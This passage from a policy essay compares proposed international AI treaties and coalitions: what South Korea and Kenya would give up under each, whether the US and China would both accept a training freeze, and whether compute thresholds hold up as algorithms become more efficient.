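| Superintelligence agreement | Sales to members under supervision | Monitor its factories, refuse most outsiders, restrict research on better chips | The right to own and buy AI chips | Declare its larger chip clusters, forgo large models |
| Agency and chip agreement | Continued trade in chips | Sell only to certified countries, regulate its own developers | Chip imports and a share of the benefits | Set up regulation that the agency would certify |
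| Two-track summits | A core seat and a chance to host | Take part in negotiations | Perhaps an invitation to the second track | Very little |
| Middle-power coalition | A share in writing the rules | Stop selling AI hardware to American companies until Washington joins | A share in writing the rules | Restrict American and Chinese AI services |

South Korea has the most to lose from the superintelligence agreement. It could keep its factories, but the Council might cap production, and the treaty would restrict the research on better AI chips and components that keeps Korean companies ahead of their competitors. If it later left, it would have to disable the equipment. It would lose even more at first by joining the middle-power coalition, because American chip designers are among its main customers. Neither plan guarantees South Korea a seat on the governing body, but it could reasonably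 ask for one, and for compensation, because the other members of either would need its help to make an embargo work.

Kenya would give up much less, since it is not about to train a model near the limit. It also has little reason to sign, because under the superintelligence agreement a country that stayed out could still rent computing power in a member's data centre and would be as safe from superintelligence as the members. Scher and colleagues mention that members could close off remote access too, but their draft does not do so.

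The agency might appeal more to Kenya, because Belfield would have it share research and benefits as well as check safeguards. Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties with aid for developing countries had many times more members than those without it. But certification requires people who know how to regulate frontier AI, and a country without them would be refused the chips it needed to build expertise. The agency would probably have to train regulators before it tested them. The two-track plan would require almost nothing of Kenya but would demote it, since Kenya was at Bletchley and belongs to the network of safety institutes.

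### Do both leaders want a freeze?

Under a treaty between the two leaders, neither has to stop alone. One could still lose more than the other by stopping, and the superintelligence agreement would preserve some of the present differences between them.

The proposed agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let owners go on running older models. Developers had used more than that to train many models already in service by 2025. Owners of the best American systems could therefore keep using them, while no Chinese company could legally use as much computing power to train a rival. In return, sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, which would end much of the current American embargo on China. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consensus, so Washington could still block them. The limits on research might also stop Chinese factories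 from improving enough to do without imported equipment.

Scher and colleagues describe the agreement as giving up the American technological lead. The United States would certainly give up the chance to extend its lead, but China could just as easily see the agreement as making that lead permanent. Each side might therefore think the other had the better deal.

They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be reason enough. The earlier model suggests that such a risk might persuade the leader before the follower. Suppose that influence matches computing power, that China has one-sixth of the two countries' total, and that each government values each year at 90% of the one before. Suppose also that racing risks an immediate disaster that ends everything, and a freeze does not. If China expects to draw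 level in five years and treats disaster only as the loss of its share, it will prefer to race unless the risk is above about 54%. If the United States expects its share to rise from 83% to 95%, it will accept a freeze once the risk is above about 8%.

The numbers are invented, and both figures should be lower because any sane government would count the death of its population as far worse than a loss of influence. But they show that the two-state core does not solve lock-in by itself. The plan works if both governments are frightened enough to stop caring about their relative positions.

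Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it could be sure that the other would too. Verification would then be the main problem, and the draft's inspectors would address it well. But their argument assumes that governments put survival first and that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which suggests that he did not see a race as self-defeating.

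Other writers have looked for ways to compensate the side that is behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A government might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. The same work points out that this would be hard to enforce, because the winner would no longer have a reason to keep the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical, mostly one-sided deal in which China threatens war over a powerful American system and then verifies that American development has slowed. China might receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

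These arrangements deal with lock-in more directly than a freeze does, because they compensate the weaker side for what it hoped to gain by catching up. Draft treaties have been vaguer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have its members "agree to collaborate on establishing measures" to share the benefits of safe AI, which leaves the terms to be negotiated later.

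### Computing power as a limit and as a test

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but their draft limits the computing power used in training because it is easier to count and nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities beforehand. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring above 10²², and does not restrict smaller runs. To make cheating difficult, it also requires supervision of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025). An unsupervised cluster of 16 could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

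But developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² after a little over four years, and somebody with 16 chips could train it in a week without telling anyone. One advance alone, the transformer design behind today's language models, may have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

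Their main reply is to restrict research on better algorithms as well. The technical body's director could also change the thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days without the Council's approval, and officials could test permitted models to see whether the limits were still safe. These measures make the limit more durable, but restricting research means that a treaty about chips also has to provide for supervising researchers, through interviews, job monitoring and foreign auditors. They acknowledge that a shift to methods that need little computing power would undermine the plan, and that early signs of change had already appeared in models that improve their answers by computing for longer during use. If existing models became able to do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them, which would be more invasive.

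Belfield starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold for the ban in the superintelligence agreement, and wants it to rise so that it always covers only a few of the largest systems. The threshold in the superintelligence agreement would have to fall if training methods improved, because a system of the same ability would be just as dangerous even if it took less computation to train. A falling threshold covers more countries each year, so a convenor who chose members by a rising one, which identifies only the leaders, could leave out states that an effective limit would have to include. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites.

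Velasco and colleagues list computing operations, with a question mark, among the possible criteria for membership of a core group. The doubt is reasonable, because a capable model can be trained with relatively little computing power. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of a threshold set at 10²⁶. If the computing power needed to match a given system keeps falling tenfold about every two years, a country could host a developer that matched an older frontier system and still fall below the threshold.

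Treaty drafters have to rely on computing power because a limit on training must work before a model exists. Convenors deciding which states to admit, however, can test models that companies have already released. They could invite the states whose developers had produced the most capable systems in the past year, and review the list before each meeting. This criterion would miss models that a government kept secret, and it would still leave out Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea unless the convenors also counted control over the chip supply.
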